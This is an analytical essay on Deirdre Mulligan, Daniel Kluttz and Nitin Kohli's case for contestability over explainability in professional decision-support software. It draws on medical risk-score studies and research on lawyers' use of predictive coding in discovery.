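# Deirdre Mulligan's work on contestability as a design goal for algorithmic systems

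## The problem of professionals relying on predictive systems

Contestability is the ability to challenge an algorithmic system's outputs and the reasoning, data and settings behind them. Deirdre Mulligan, a professor at the School of Information of the University of California, Berkeley, argues that designers should build this ability into software that advises doctors, lawyers and other professionals. *Shaping Our Tools* (2020), a book chapter she wrote with Daniel Kluttz and Nitin Kohli, is the main statement of this argument. It deals with decision-support systems, which advise a person who remains responsible for the decision. Such a system could estimate a patient's risk of breast cancer or sort documents for a lawsuit.

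Mulligan trained as a lawyer and is a faculty director of the Berkeley Center for Law & Technology, according to her Knight First Amendment Institute biography, *Deirdre K. Mulligan*. Under President Biden she was Principal Deputy U.S. Chief Technology Officer and directed the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Office, which, according to the archived White House site, coordinated federal AI policy. Kluttz, a sociologist and former lawyer, left Berkeley for Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI in 2019, as he says in Sullivan, Charo and Kluttz's *AI Testing and Evaluation*, a Microsoft podcast. Kohli studied mathematics and statistics before finishing a Berkeley doctorate in information science in 2021, according to iSchools, an association of information schools.

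Mulligan, Kluttz and Kohli posted the first version of *Shaping Our Tools* (2019) on SSRN, a repository for working papers, on 10 January 2019 and revised it that summer. Cambridge University Press published it online on 24 August 2020 as a chapter in *After the Digital Tornado*, edited by Kevin Werbach. In the SSRN abstract, Mulligan and her coauthors announce a discussion of clinical decision support, the software that health professionals consult about diagnosis and treatment. In the published introduction, they instead announce a discussion of predictive coding, machine-learning software that sorts documents for disclosure in litigation. After the introduction, they mention predictive coding only once, in passing, and most of the worked examples are still medical. The chapter is best read as a conceptual argument with illustrations. Kluttz and Mulligan studied lawyers' use of such software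 in separate work.

### From written rules to learned ones

Computers advised professionals long before machine learning became common. The older programs, called expert systems, ran on rules that engineers wrote down, ideally after learning them from skilled practitioners. For example, a medical program might have a rule to flag possible pneumonia if a patient has a fever, a cough and crackling sounds in the lungs. Elderly patients may have pneumonia without a fever, so a physician who thinks the rule is wrong for them can find it and explain the problem.

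The developers of a predictive model choose its type and the past cases, with known outcomes, that it will learn from. A training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs match those outcomes as closely as possible. The decision rules therefore come from the procedure rather than directly from the developers. Kluttz and colleagues call this "design by data" and count it as the first of three difficulties that predictive models bring into expert work.

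The contrast makes expert systems look a little better than they are. The legal scholar Danielle Citron, whose 2008 article the authors cite, found that programmers who turned public policy into code often altered the policy in the process, and that administrators could not see the change. Written rules can mislead too, but someone looking for the error can examine the rule itself.

For Mulligan and her co-authors, how much design by data matters depends on what the model predicts. If a model predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within thirty days, anyone with the admission records can check whether it was right. If it predicts whether a patient has pneumonia, checking it requires a professional's diagnosis, which is the same judgement the model learns to imitate. Expertise therefore has to pass from doctors into the model, and back from the model to the doctors who use it,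 and Mulligan and her colleagues see problems in both directions.

The distinction between predicting readmission and diagnosing pneumonia is less sharp than the examples suggest. Readmission depends partly on a doctor's decision to admit, so the records show that a patient came back but not whether the patient needed to. The prediction also can't be checked until a month later, so on the day of discharge a doctor with a readmission score has no more proof than a doctor with a pneumonia score. A hospital can still use its records to count correct and incorrect readmission predictions without asking for a second opinion, whereas the same count for pneumonia would be open to dispute.

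The next difficulty is opacity, which follows largely from design by data. Some learned models are easy to read. Logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability, so a doctor can see how much the patient's age contributed. A shallow decision tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions. Neural networks pass the inputs through many layers of such sums, and ensemble methods pool the outputs of many separate models; in both, a reader can't pick the rule out of the arithmetic. Professionals can only guess at the reasoning from which inputs produce which outputs. The engineers can't see much more, which is why Mulligan and her co-authors speak of "opacity to designer". They also cite the sociologist Jenna Burrell, who distinguishes three sources of opacity: corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and the complexity and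 scale of the algorithms themselves. Disclosure fixes secrecy and training fixes illiteracy, but neither does much about complexity.

Another difficulty is that these models' behaviour varies from case to case and may change over time. A factor that weighs heavily for one patient may hardly count for another, and the same patient may receive a different score next year because the model has learned from new data. Mulligan and her co-authors treat these two kinds of variation together, but they deserve separate treatment. Any rule with exceptions treats people differently, as does a good doctor. Change over time is a problem only where developers keep updating the model, since a model frozen after training gives the same answer to the same inputs. When a model is opaque, professionals can learn how it behaves only by observing its inputs and outputs, and an update may make a year of such learning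 out of date.

### What the authors fear

Kluttz and colleagues worry that professionals who cannot check a system will trust it too much or too little. Excessive trust often takes the form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Too little trust leads professionals to ignore good advice. For example, a radiologist who has seen a program make two mistakes may dismiss its next result even though it is correct.

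The chapter's evidence of overreliance is a 2012 review by Kate Goddard and colleagues of automation bias in health care and a 2015 paper by Bussone and colleagues on trust in clinical decision support. It does not report how often the bias occurs or how much harm it does, so the danger is plausible but unmeasured. The news stories that open the chapter are even weaker evidence. Russian manipulation on Facebook, deaths in self-driving cars and Volkswagen's evasion of air-quality rules all involve software and harm, but only the example of unequal bail decisions comes near the situation of a professional weighing a machine's advice.

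People who hand a task to a machine stop practising it and gradually lose the skill, which they may need most when the machine fails. Mulligan and her co-authors also argue that new technology can take control away from professionals while liability rules still hold them responsible. They draw on Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019; preprint 2016), which takes its title from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with little control over an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

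One of Elish's cases, the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, involved both lost skill and misplaced blame. Ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors, and it reverted to a mode in which the pilots had primary control. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated Airbus aircraft, watching systems more than steering. One of them pulled the nose up, although recovery from a stall requires pushing it down. The plane hit the Atlantic four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, and all 228 people on board died. American news outlets led with the pilots' errors and typically waited until the second half of a report to mention that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors. Elish finds the same pattern in coverage of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators shut off cooling pumps after the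 control room gave them misleading information about the water in the system.

Elish limits the idea to public perceptions of blame and leaves aside theories of legal liability, whereas Kluttz and colleagues also apply it to liability. Blame does not always fall on the operator. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, investigators traced the fault to its software and the lawsuits went to the manufacturer. Elish also acknowledges that automation has made flying much safer overall. A cockpit is also an extreme setting, since the pilots of Flight 447 had minutes, while a lawyer reviewing documents may have weeks to check what the machine has done.

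### Handing a task from a person to a machine

These worries rest on the idea of a handoff, which Mulligan developed with Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology. A handoff is the transfer of a task from one part of a system to another, such as from a person to software. In *The Concept of Handoff as a Model for Ethical Analysis and Design*, Mulligan and Nissenbaum reject the assumption that a system's ethics and politics stay the same when a replacement performs the same function. In *Algorithmic Transparency and Participation through the Handoff Lens*, which Mulligan co-wrote, Abdu, Chambers and colleagues (2024) say that an analyst should examine the system's functions, its human and technical components, where those components connect, how they act on one another, and what triggered the change. Mulligan and Nissenbaum use the example of locking mobile phones. Passcodes and, later,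 fingerprint or face recognition all control access to the phone, yet each change altered the roles of developers and users and the range of threats to privacy. The same questions apply to a law firm that replaces junior lawyers with document-sorting software. The function is still to find the relevant documents, but a partner can no longer ask a junior lawyer why a letter went into the wrong pile, and somebody outside the firm may now have decided what counts as relevant enough.

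Mulligan was using the term by December 2016, when she gave a talk on AI policy titled *Handoffs with Integrity*. Her slides list complexity, and systems that keep learning from data and experience, among the new challenges for governance. She also wrote in them that "backend transparency is insufficient" and called for methods of participation. She still counted explainability, a system's capacity to give people understandable reasons for its outputs, among the tools that regulators and the public would need. By 2019 she and her co-authors had grown more critical of relying on explainability.

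### The several meanings of transparency

The usual response to opaque software is to call for transparency. Kluttz and colleagues ask what exactly should become transparent, and American law alone contains several answers. The Privacy Act of 1974 requires a federal agency to publish a notice before it creates a new system of records on individuals, so that no such system exists in secret. The notice must state the system's name and location, the kinds of people and records it covers, and how the agency will use, store and dispose of the records. The Freedom of Information Act lets people request documents that the federal government controls, and through them learn the rules by which a system or process reaches its decisions. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act applies to individual decisions, entitling a person who is denied credit to the specific, principal reasons.

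Academic disciplines also differ in what they mean by openness. Computer scientists usually mean openness about a model's inner workings or its outputs, and they pay less attention to the inputs and to the choices people made while building it. Social scientists and statisticians want others to be able to reproduce the work, so they also expect to learn how researchers gathered and cleaned the data, which methods they used, and how they set the thresholds and hyperparameters (settings fixed before training).

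Thresholds show why the wider meaning matters to a professional. Suppose that a model gives a patient a score of 0.4 for the risk of cancer. The doctor sees a reassuring label if the cut-off for "high risk" is 0.5 and an alarming one if it is 0.3, even though the model and the patient are the same. Somebody has decided how many false alarms to accept in order to miss fewer cancers, and a doctor who sees only the label will not know that this decision was made.

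Mulligan and her coauthors do not assess how well each kind of transparency would serve professionals in their daily work, but their account of predictive models explains why each falls short. A notice that a system exists helps citizens, but a doctor using the system already knows that. Access to decision rules helps when a person can understand them, but Mulligan and her coauthors point out that people cannot understand how some algorithms work even with full access to the code and data. The reasons given to a credit applicant concern one case and arrive after the decision, while a professional needs to judge the advice beforehand and notice patterns across many cases. The social scientists' version of transparency comes closest to meeting professionals' needs because it exposes the human choices in the model. Still, even a full account of how developers built a model describes it at one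 moment, and that description will become inaccurate if the model keeps learning.

These forms also give the professional no way to challenge the system. Privacy laws do let people correct the data that an organisation holds about them, but a doctor who learns that the cut-off is 0.5 and believes it should be 0.3 can only ignore the system or complain to whoever bought it.

Mulligan and her co-authors consider transparency necessary but not sufficient. They list training data, inputs and decision rules among the things a professional needs to know in order to question a system. Mulligan maintains this position in later work with Abdu and colleagues. After reviewing the research on transparency, they conclude that revealing the inner workings of algorithms can fail to produce participation, contestability or trust when it ignores the organisations and power relations around them. Computer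 scientists had meanwhile begun to treat transparency as a means of helping users understand how a machine reaches its decisions, and they favoured building systems that could explain themselves.

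## Why the authors prefer contestability to explainability

Mulligan, Kluttz and Kohli think it reasonable to want machines that explain themselves, since an explanation can help users find a system's limits and prevent harm. In *Shaping Our Tools* they nevertheless conclude that calls for explainability should give way to regulation that promotes contestable design, which builds challenge and correction into a system's ordinary use. They do not number the steps of their argument, but it has three premises and a conclusion:

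1. Professionals who use a decision-support system responsibly have to engage with it actively, by questioning its advice and the reasoning behind it.
2. Explanations, which are mostly static, do not reliably produce this engagement.
3. Systems that let professionals query them, disagree with them and adjust them can produce it.
4. Regulation should therefore promote contestable design in place of explainability.

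Mulligan and her co-authors find in American law an expectation that professionals should think about the advice they receive. Congress exempted some clinical software from regulation as a medical device, provided that health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations and need not rely primarily on them. In *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981), a federal appeals court considered a flight chart that misleadingly showed two kinds of information at different scales. A lower court had found the pilots not negligent. The appeals court held that they had been negligent because they relied on the chart's graphics and disregarded its words and figures, and it divided the fault.

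Both examples support active engagement, but they support contestable design less strongly. A doctor who can review the basis for a recommendation has, in effect, an explanation. The wording the authors quote from the device law does not require software that the doctor can correct.

### What people expect from an explanation

The authors' doubts about explanations start from *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), in which the computer scientist Tim Miller surveyed more than 200 social science papers on how people explain things to one another. Mulligan and her co-authors take from the survey that explanations are causal, contrastive, selective and social. Miller lists only the last three as major findings and stresses that explaining involves more than presenting causes. The authors compare these properties with an imaginary model that uses 500 features, or pieces of information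 about a patient, to classify the patient's risk of breast cancer as low, medium or high.

A causal explanation of a model's output describes why the model classified a patient as high risk. It may reveal nothing about what causes cancer, because the model has learned only correlations. The authors accept that someone could give such an explanation, but they doubt that it would add much to a doctor's understanding.

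A contrastive explanation answers a question such as "Why high risk rather than medium?" One answer could be that a lower value on one measurement would have changed the label. Mulligan and her co-authors think this form suits classifiers better because classifiers are trained to choose among a fixed set of labels. They describe a fairly good fit here, although they begin the discussion by saying that machine learning raises difficulties for all four features.

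People explain a decision by giving a few main reasons and leaving out the rest. A doctor who reads a list of all 500 features will learn almost nothing about why the model chose its label, so somebody has to pick out the features that mattered for this patient. Human doctors also have to choose which reasons to give, but the problem is more serious with a machine, because a doctor who sees five plausible reasons cannot easily find out that the label depended mostly on a sixth, implausible one.

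Finally, explanations are social, in that one person passes knowledge to another. The authors think that a complex model makes this difficult, for instance when a patient's age matters only in combination with a certain scan result. They suggest that knowledge may have to pass from the human to the machine instead. This is a narrow reading of Miller, who describes explanation as part of a conversation or other interaction in which the two sides may argue about the explanation itself. A system that explained itself this way would already let a doctor ask further questions and object.

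Miller's survey is a much stronger argument against fixed on-screen explanations than against explanation in general. The authors partly accept this. They observe that policy debates and most research treat explanations as static, and they propose that machine learning could adapt explanations to the user's expertise. They also cite a review of interactive explanations that let people ask what the output would be with different data, or why the system did not give a different one.

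### Whether explanations improve decisions

*Shaping Our Tools* describes the relationship between explanations and correct decisions as "not conclusive", because some researchers had found that explanations improved decisions and others that they made them worse. Newer reviews have not settled the matter. In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians, 13 of which measured how explanations affected performance. Explanations improved performance in five studies, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. In three studies, they made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. In two others, explanations of incorrect advice had the desired effect of making clinicians trust the system less.

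A review of medical imaging studies appears more favourable to explainability. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, found 34 studies that explicitly measured the effect on clinicians' decisions. Of these, 23 reported a benefit, six had mixed results, four found no effect and one found harm. Some of the benefit may come from the AI's prediction rather than the explanation, because the review includes comparisons with clinicians who had no AI at all. In one of its positive examples, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans correctly 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with a prediction and 88.5% with a prediction and an explanation, but the gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant.

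The more rigorous studies in the same review are less encouraging. Forty-five emergency physicians saw predictions with heatmaps, which mark the parts of an X-ray that most influenced the model, and did not change their diagnoses. In a breast-cancer study of 28 clinicians, more detailed explanations lowered accuracy. Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a model's errors, and only two of those found that they did. In one, the designers made it harder to accept predictions quickly; in the other, they showed explanations for opposing conclusions. Mulligan and her co-authors could fairly cite both as support, since each design pushes clinicians to challenge the model's predictions.

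Outside medicine, *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reports little evidence that explanations improve decisions or help people rely on a system appropriately. However, in the newest large analysis, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026, *AutoAnalysis*) combined 420 papers on people working with generative AI and found that people improved more over their unaided performance when the AI gave an explanation. They call this analysis exploratory because studies with explanations may also differ in other ways. They also excluded experiments with simple predictive models, so their result provides little evidence about a risk score in a hospital.

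The reviews support the claim that explanations do not reliably improve decisions. Whether explanations also fail to produce engagement is harder to test, because most of this research measures accuracy. A doctor can become more accurate by deferring to a good model without thinking, or can question every output and still get the answer wrong. The reviews also cover few systems like those Mulligan and her co-authors recommend. Only three of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues examined used interactive systems. Disappointing results for static explanations are a reason to try something else, but they do not show that contestable systems would do better.

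### Challenge from within the system

Mulligan and her co-authors note that privacy and consumer protection laws already protect a basic form of contestability when they let people dispute a particular outcome. As a design goal, contestability also means that people should be able to engage with the system throughout its use, and that users, designers and the people affected by its decisions should all have a say in how it performs.

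The authors distinguish the two approaches mainly by where people challenge the system. In their view, an approach built on explanations leaves questioning and disagreement to "out-of-band activities", such as appeals and procedures for exceptions, while a contestable system would make room for them in the ordinary work. Suppose a doctor thinks the breast-cancer model has rated a patient too high. With a fixed explanation, the doctor can read the reasons but cannot respond to them. In a contestable system, the doctor might notice on the same screen that someone had entered the family history wrongly, correct it and see the rating change. A doctor who still disagreed could record why, and the developers could use many such records to revise the model.

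Appeals outside the system are still useful. A hospital committee can be independent of the company that sold the software, and it can ask whether the hospital should use the software at all, which the vendor has little reason to ask in its interface.

For more detailed guidance, the authors turn to *Designing contestability* by Hirsch, Merced and colleagues (2017), who designed a machine-learning tool for assessing and training psychotherapists. Hirsch and colleagues recommend introducing such a system in phases, with expert users who have the time and encouragement to point out its mistakes. They also want users to be able to trace a summary score to the individual predictions behind it. A therapist who received a poor score for a session could then find the exchange that lowered it and dispute the system's assessment of that exchange.

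Their remaining principle deals with harm that can't be seen in any single case. Users should be able to ask questions and record disagreements, and the system should monitor its own overall effects. If therapists who treat one group of patients kept disputing their scores, the pattern could reveal a bias that each therapist alone would take for an isolated error. Hirsch and colleagues worried that managers might use the tool to judge staff crudely, to the harm of therapists and patients.

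Hirsch and colleagues proposed contestability for systems that evaluate human behaviour, so their therapists had a personal reason to challenge a bad score. A doctor who receives a wrong prediction about a patient has less at stake personally and may have twenty other patients waiting. Doctors could therefore use contestability features much less than therapists would, and evidence is needed on whether professionals do question their tools.

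### Who sets the threshold

The authors' most practical proposal concerns thresholds. They say that professionals should "at the very least" set these where they use the system, and that the choice should remain visible. An invented example shows what is at stake. Suppose that a hospital screens 1,000 patients, of whom 50 are ill, and can choose between two cut-offs:

| | Higher cut-off | Lower cut-off |
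|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 100 | 250 |
| Ill patients found | 35 | 45 |
| Ill patients missed | 15 | 5 |
| False alarms | 65 | 205 |

The lower cut-off finds ten more ill patients but raises 140 more false alarms, or 14 for each additional patient found. Most doctors would probably accept this if the next step is a cheap blood test and the disease is deadly, but they might refuse if the next step is surgery to remove tissue. The choice can't be made from the model alone, because it depends on the follow-up test, the disease and the hospital's capacity. A vendor that sets a default cut-off makes this choice for the hospital, and doctors may never see it.

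Letting doctors decide raises a problem that the authors do not resolve. If each doctor sets a personal cut-off, two patients with the same score may receive different care. A department could avoid this by agreeing on one cut-off, publishing the numbers behind it and reviewing it regularly, but individual doctors would then have less power to adjust the tool.

### How far the two ideas differ

The tools that Mulligan and her coauthors cite as promising make the contrast between contestability and explainability look less sharp. Google's What-If Tool lets users change the data to see how a model responds, compare models and test fairness constraints. LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, helps people understand a single prediction. It makes many slightly altered copies of a case, records the model's output for each and fits a much simpler model to the results. The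 simpler model shows roughly which features mattered for cases like that one. Both tools explain models, but neither by itself lets a doctor correct one.

Much of the research that the authors cite for contestability also concerns explanation. According to a footnote in *Shaping Our Tools*, one group of experiments found that explanations could help users understand a system and give feedback that improved its algorithm. Another study found that drivers of electric cars felt less anxious when the display showed the uncertainty in their remaining range. These findings suggest that good information helps people engage with a system, but they provide little evidence that contestable systems work where explainable ones fail.

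In reply, Mulligan and her co-authors acknowledge that LIME and the What-If Tool only bring information to the surface, but say the tools could support professional judgement if designers combined them with an interactive interface. On this view, an explanation is one part of a contestable system. The doctor also needs a way to act on it, by testing an alternative, changing a setting or sending a correction to the people who maintain the model. The authors cite Luana Micallef and colleagues, who improved predictions from small data sets by asking experts which features were relevant. This is closer to what the authors want, because the experts' knowledge changed the model.

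This reply is persuasive, but it weakens the conclusion that contestability should replace explainability. If doctors need explanations to challenge a system well, a regulator who wants contestable design has to require explanations too. The argument better supports the milder claim in the SSRN abstract of *Shaping Our Tools*, that contestability has "distinct advantages" over transparency and explainability.

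Researchers on explainability have moved towards the authors' position. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Miller proposed that users put forward a hypothesis, such as a possible diagnosis, and that systems supply evidence for and against it instead of recommending an answer and defending it. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested such a system in *Towards the New XAI*. People made more accurate decisions and relied on the system less than when they received a recommendation or only an explanation, although they were slightly more likely to reject good advice than with a recommendation. The method also takes more mental effort, and *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) acknowledges that decision-makers may prefer a simple recommendation because it is easier.

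This is some of the best evidence that letting people question a system can improve their decisions. However, Miller's proposal covers only half of contestable design, because the user can examine the evidence but can't correct the model. Miller also insists that the new approach counts as explainable AI. The practical disagreement with Mulligan and her co-authors is therefore mostly about whether professionals should be able to change the system as well as question it.

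Regulators would need to know what a contestable system looks like, and the authors call contestable design "a research agenda, not a suite of settled techniques". They expect the right information and interactions to differ between professions and settings. A law could already require vendors to show their thresholds and let hospitals change them. But a general duty to make systems contestable would be much harder to enforce, because inspectors would have no agreed way to tell whether a system invites serious challenge or just collects comments that nobody reads.

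### Contesting a decision without understanding it

Walmsley (2020), a philosopher at University College Cork, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency* that designers can sometimes leave explanations out of a contestable system. Walmsley points out that a person can challenge a decision as wrong or unfair without knowing exactly how the system reached it. Where nobody can understand a model's inner workings, Walmsley tentatively offers contestability as a substitute, and cites Mulligan, Kluttz and Kohli among those who suggested designing for it. A human could review the output, users could judge the system's fairness during development, and the model could learn from later challenges by treating them as error signals.

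Walmsley discusses COMPAS, a commercial program that scores defendants' risk of committing another crime. Its owner keeps the calculations secret, but journalists at ProPublica could still challenge the program because they had results for many people. They compared its scores with what defendants later did, and found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have been labeled higher-risk. Walmsley acknowledges that bias in a single decision is harder to confirm, since someone can usually find a plausible justification for it. Feedback can also go wrong, because the people who correct a system may be biased or mistaken.

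Other writers hold that contesting a decision requires an explanation. The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, whom Mulligan and her co-authors quote in a footnote, argued in 2016 that algorithmic decisions with serious effects on people must be "comprehensible as well as contestable". The European Commission's expert group wrote in its 2019 ethics guidelines, which Walmsley quotes, that the process behind decisions should be explicable if people are to contest them effectively. Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 21 people about decisions by public AI systems. The participants, who all had experience of renting out their homes, wanted help in making sense of a decision as well as support in contesting it, and the researchers call for explanations tailored to that purpose.

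Much of this dispute depends on what a person wants to contest. A doctor with a clear biopsy result can show that a prediction was wrong without knowing anything about the model. To choose a better threshold, the doctor needs the number of errors at each cut-off, but not an account of the model's reasoning. A doctor who suspects that the model gives too much weight to age does need some account of that reasoning, or at least a way to change the age and see how the score changes. Mulligan and her co-authors want professionals to be able to make all three kinds of challenge. Walmsley's argument covers the biopsy case and much of the threshold case, but a challenge to the model's reasoning requires the kind of explanation that Hildebrandt demands.

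## Whether lawyers and doctors question their tools

Lawyers who use predictive coding already have some of the powers that Mulligan, Kluttz and Kohli want professionals to have. They choose the examples the software learns from, and they can see its prediction for every document. Mulligan studied these lawyers, first with Kluttz and later with Emma Lurie, and found that they had little curiosity about how the software worked.

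### How predictive coding works

In an American civil lawsuit, each side can demand documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery. A worker suing over unpaid wages, for example, can ask the employer for salary records and any emails about them. The employer's lawyers search the files, hand over the "responsive" documents (those the request covers) and hold back privileged ones, such as confidential legal advice. The lawyers must make a reasonable inquiry and certify that their answer is complete and correct to the best of their knowledge, as Guha, Henderson and Zambrano explain in *Gamesmanship in Modern Discovery Tech*. Judges usually step in only when the two sides can't agree. Each side therefore relies on its opponent to find evidence that may damage the opponent's own case.

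A large company may have millions of documents to search, and a 2012 RAND study found that review and production could cost nearly $18,000 per gigabyte. Predictive coding reduces how much lawyers have to read. They first label a sample of documents as responsive or not. A training procedure then finds the combinations of words, phrases and other features that separate the two groups, and the model scores the remaining documents. In the older workflow, TAR 1.0, experts train the model on a sample and then apply it to everything else. In TAR 2.0, the software keeps giving reviewers the documents most likely to be responsive and retrains on their labels until few new responsive ones turn up.

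Lawyers judge the result by recall, the share of all responsive documents that the system found, and precision, the share of flagged documents that are responsive. According to Guha and colleagues, litigants often agree on 70% for each.

### What the lawyers said

Kluttz and Mulligan published their study as *Automated Decision Support Technologies and the Legal Profession* (2019) in the Berkeley Technology Law Journal. The abstract for its conference version, Mulligan and Kluttz's *AI, Professionals, and Professional Work* (2019), describes interviews with companies that sell document-sorting systems and with the legal professionals who decide whether and how to use them. Kluttz and Mulligan argue that governance should put lawyers and systems "in deeper conversation", so that lawyers can understand or challenge a system without having to go outside it.

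For *Who needs imagination?*, a 2021 workshop paper, Lurie and Mulligan interviewed 20 American legal professionals who design, use or buy algorithmic systems, and watched 15 hours of training videos. The interviewees showed little knowledge of the algorithms and little interest in learning more. One consultant said that nobody questions a tool once it is software, and a senior partner said that people treat AI as magic. Many interviewees at first suggested that the researchers talk to someone else at their firm, even though they had described themselves, or been recommended by others, as leaders in using the technology. About three quarters of the main training video from Relativity, the leading vendor, covered how to navigate the interface.

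The finding is surprising because the sociologist Angèle Christin had found that judges distrusted risk scores and preferred their own opinions. Lurie and Mulligan point out that document-sorting software does not evaluate the lawyers who use it or control their careers. They also suggest that lawyers' power over the inputs and outputs may satisfy their curiosity by making them think they understand the system. That would be a problem for contestable design, since a doctor who can move a threshold or correct an entry might gain the same false confidence.

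Lurie and Mulligan identify three causes of the lack of curiosity, the first of which is the arrival of new specialists. Firms hire technical staff and rely on vendors to choose and configure the tools and explain them to clients and courts. Lawyers treat this as technical work, even though it involves legal judgements they remain responsible for. One specialist said that his company had almost never seen a statistical protocol that could survive basic scrutiny, because the people debating it in court were not statisticians.

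Market incentives also discourage lawyers from questioning their tools. Vendors increasingly contract directly with a law firm's corporate clients, who may tell the firm which platform to use. A client's legal department wants to show its board that costs have fallen, the firm wants to advertise the latest technology, and the vendor wants to sell software, so none of them gains much from discovering that the software works badly.

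Discovery law protects lawyers from the most visible failures. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), federal magistrate judge Andrew Peck became the first judge to approve computer-assisted review. Courts have since given the party producing documents wide latitude over its methods, and they tend to endorse whatever the two sides agree on. Parties also negotiate "claw-back" agreements under Federal Rule of Evidence 502(d), which let them retrieve a privileged document they handed over by mistake without losing the privilege. Interviewees wanted to discuss accidental disclosure more than any other failure, and were generally unconcerned about relevant documents the software had missed.

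These causes are plausible, but Lurie and Mulligan offer them as possibilities for further research, and 20 interviews cannot show which matters most. They also did not measure how often lawyers checked the software or how many documents it missed. A lack of curiosity is not always careless, since doctors rely on laboratory tests without knowing the chemistry, and a lawyer can reasonably leave statistics to a statistician, as long as somebody checks the results.

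### The documents nobody reads

An invented example shows why the missed documents matter. Suppose that a company has 100,000 documents, of which 5,000 are relevant, and the software flags 6,000:

| | Relevant | Not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4,000 | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 93,000 | 94,000 |

Reviewers who read all the flagged documents can remove the 2,000 irrelevant ones, which raises precision from 67% to 100%. The work then looks excellent, since the other side receives only relevant documents, but recall is still 80% because the reviewers never see the 1,000 relevant documents among the 94,000 that weren't flagged.

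Lawyers can estimate this loss with an elusion test, which samples the documents that the software set aside. *10 Things New Lawyers Should Know About Technology-Assisted Review* (Guruli, 2026) describes it as a common method. The sample has to be large, because in the example only one in 94 of the unflagged documents is relevant, and a lawyer who reads 100 of them has about a one-in-three chance of finding nothing. A sample of 1,500 should contain about 16 relevant documents, enough for a rough estimate of the total. Yet when the lawyers in Lurie and Mulligan's study routinely reviewed the software's results, they looked almost exclusively at the documents it had selected for production.

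Even a good estimate of recall can hide a serious gap. In *Vulnerabilities in Discovery Tech* (2022), Guha, Henderson and Zambrano warn about using one model for requests on two topics, because the larger topic can drown out the smaller. Suppose 4,500 relevant documents concern prices and 500 concern a secret meeting. A model that finds 3,950 of the first group and 50 of the second has 80% recall but misses 90% of the documents about the meeting.

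These lawyers may also have less to gain from finding a mistake than the doctors in *Shaping Our Tools* do. A doctor who corrects a wrong prediction helps the patient, but a lawyer who finds a missed document may have to give the other side evidence against the lawyer's own client. The opposing lawyers have a strong reason to look for missed documents, but they can't see the files.

The study therefore weakens the premise that professionals will engage with a system that lets them question and adjust it, since the professionals it examined had money, status and considerable control but mostly left the questions to others. It doesn't refute the premise, because the software gave lawyers little help in challenging the software itself. They could change the examples and watch the predictions change, but they couldn't see how the model reached those predictions, and much of their training was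 about which buttons to press.

### Getting lawyers to look

Defenders of contestable design could reply that a system has to prompt engagement as well as permit it. Document-sorting software could, for instance, keep a review open until a lawyer had read a random sample of the unflagged documents, and then show the estimated number of missed documents beside the cut-off. This fits Mulligan and Kluttz's call for attention to the interactions that draw out human expertise. But a lawyer who wants to keep costs down can still click through the sample without reading it, so incentives have to change too. Two of the three causes that Lurie and Mulligan identify, the market and the discovery rules, lie outside the software.

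A court can give lawyers the incentive they lack to question their tools. A 2018 order in a price-fixing case about broiler chickens set out a check on the whole collection, including documents that the software had excluded. Reviewers had to judge a sample without knowing how the software or an earlier reviewer had classified each document. National Law Review's *Does the LLMperor Have New Clothes?* (2024) explains that this blinding matters because knowing an earlier decision influences reviewers. The procedure makes lawyers examine documents they would otherwise skip, and makes it harder for them to simply agree with the software.

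Lawyers have also shown much more interest when they helped design the test. *An Uncommon Task* (Delgado, Barocas and Levy, 2022) studied the Legal Track, research exercises that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology hosted from 2006 to 2011. Lawyers and computer scientists worked together in an extended simulation of the discovery process. The lawyers largely drove the goals of the evaluation, and the participants connected statistical measures such as recall to the goals of discovery. The work also drew attention to the weaknesses of manual review. These lawyers had joined a research project, so they were probably more curious than most, but their involvement suggests that the indifference in the later interviews comes at least partly from working conditions.

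Legal scholars have used the Berkeley research mainly in a debate about who should control discovery. Guha and colleagues cite Kluttz and Mulligan among those who warn that lawyers cannot rely uncritically on outside advisers. Guha and colleagues then list ways a party could sabotage the software or let it fail, such as leaving one kind of email out of the training examples or stopping the search too early. In *Technological Opacity & Procedural Injustice*, Endo raises the related concern that technology litigants cannot understand may weaken their ability to take part in their own case.

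Guha and colleagues are more optimistic. They think the right review processes can prevent abuse, and that lawyers with technical knowledge and assistance can supervise the software without surrendering control to engineers. They favour better performance measures and shared benchmarks over more disclosure about the process. Their proposal requires less curiosity from individual lawyers than contestable design does, because a lawyer can insist on a good test result without exploring the model, though someone still has to demand the test.

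### When a language model does the reviewing

Newer products use large language models, which need no labelled examples. Lawyers describe what they are looking for in a prompt, and the model classifies each document. According to Minerva26's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026), Relativity's version, aiR, also writes a reason for each decision. Lawyers gain explanations but no longer teach the system by labelling documents one at a time.

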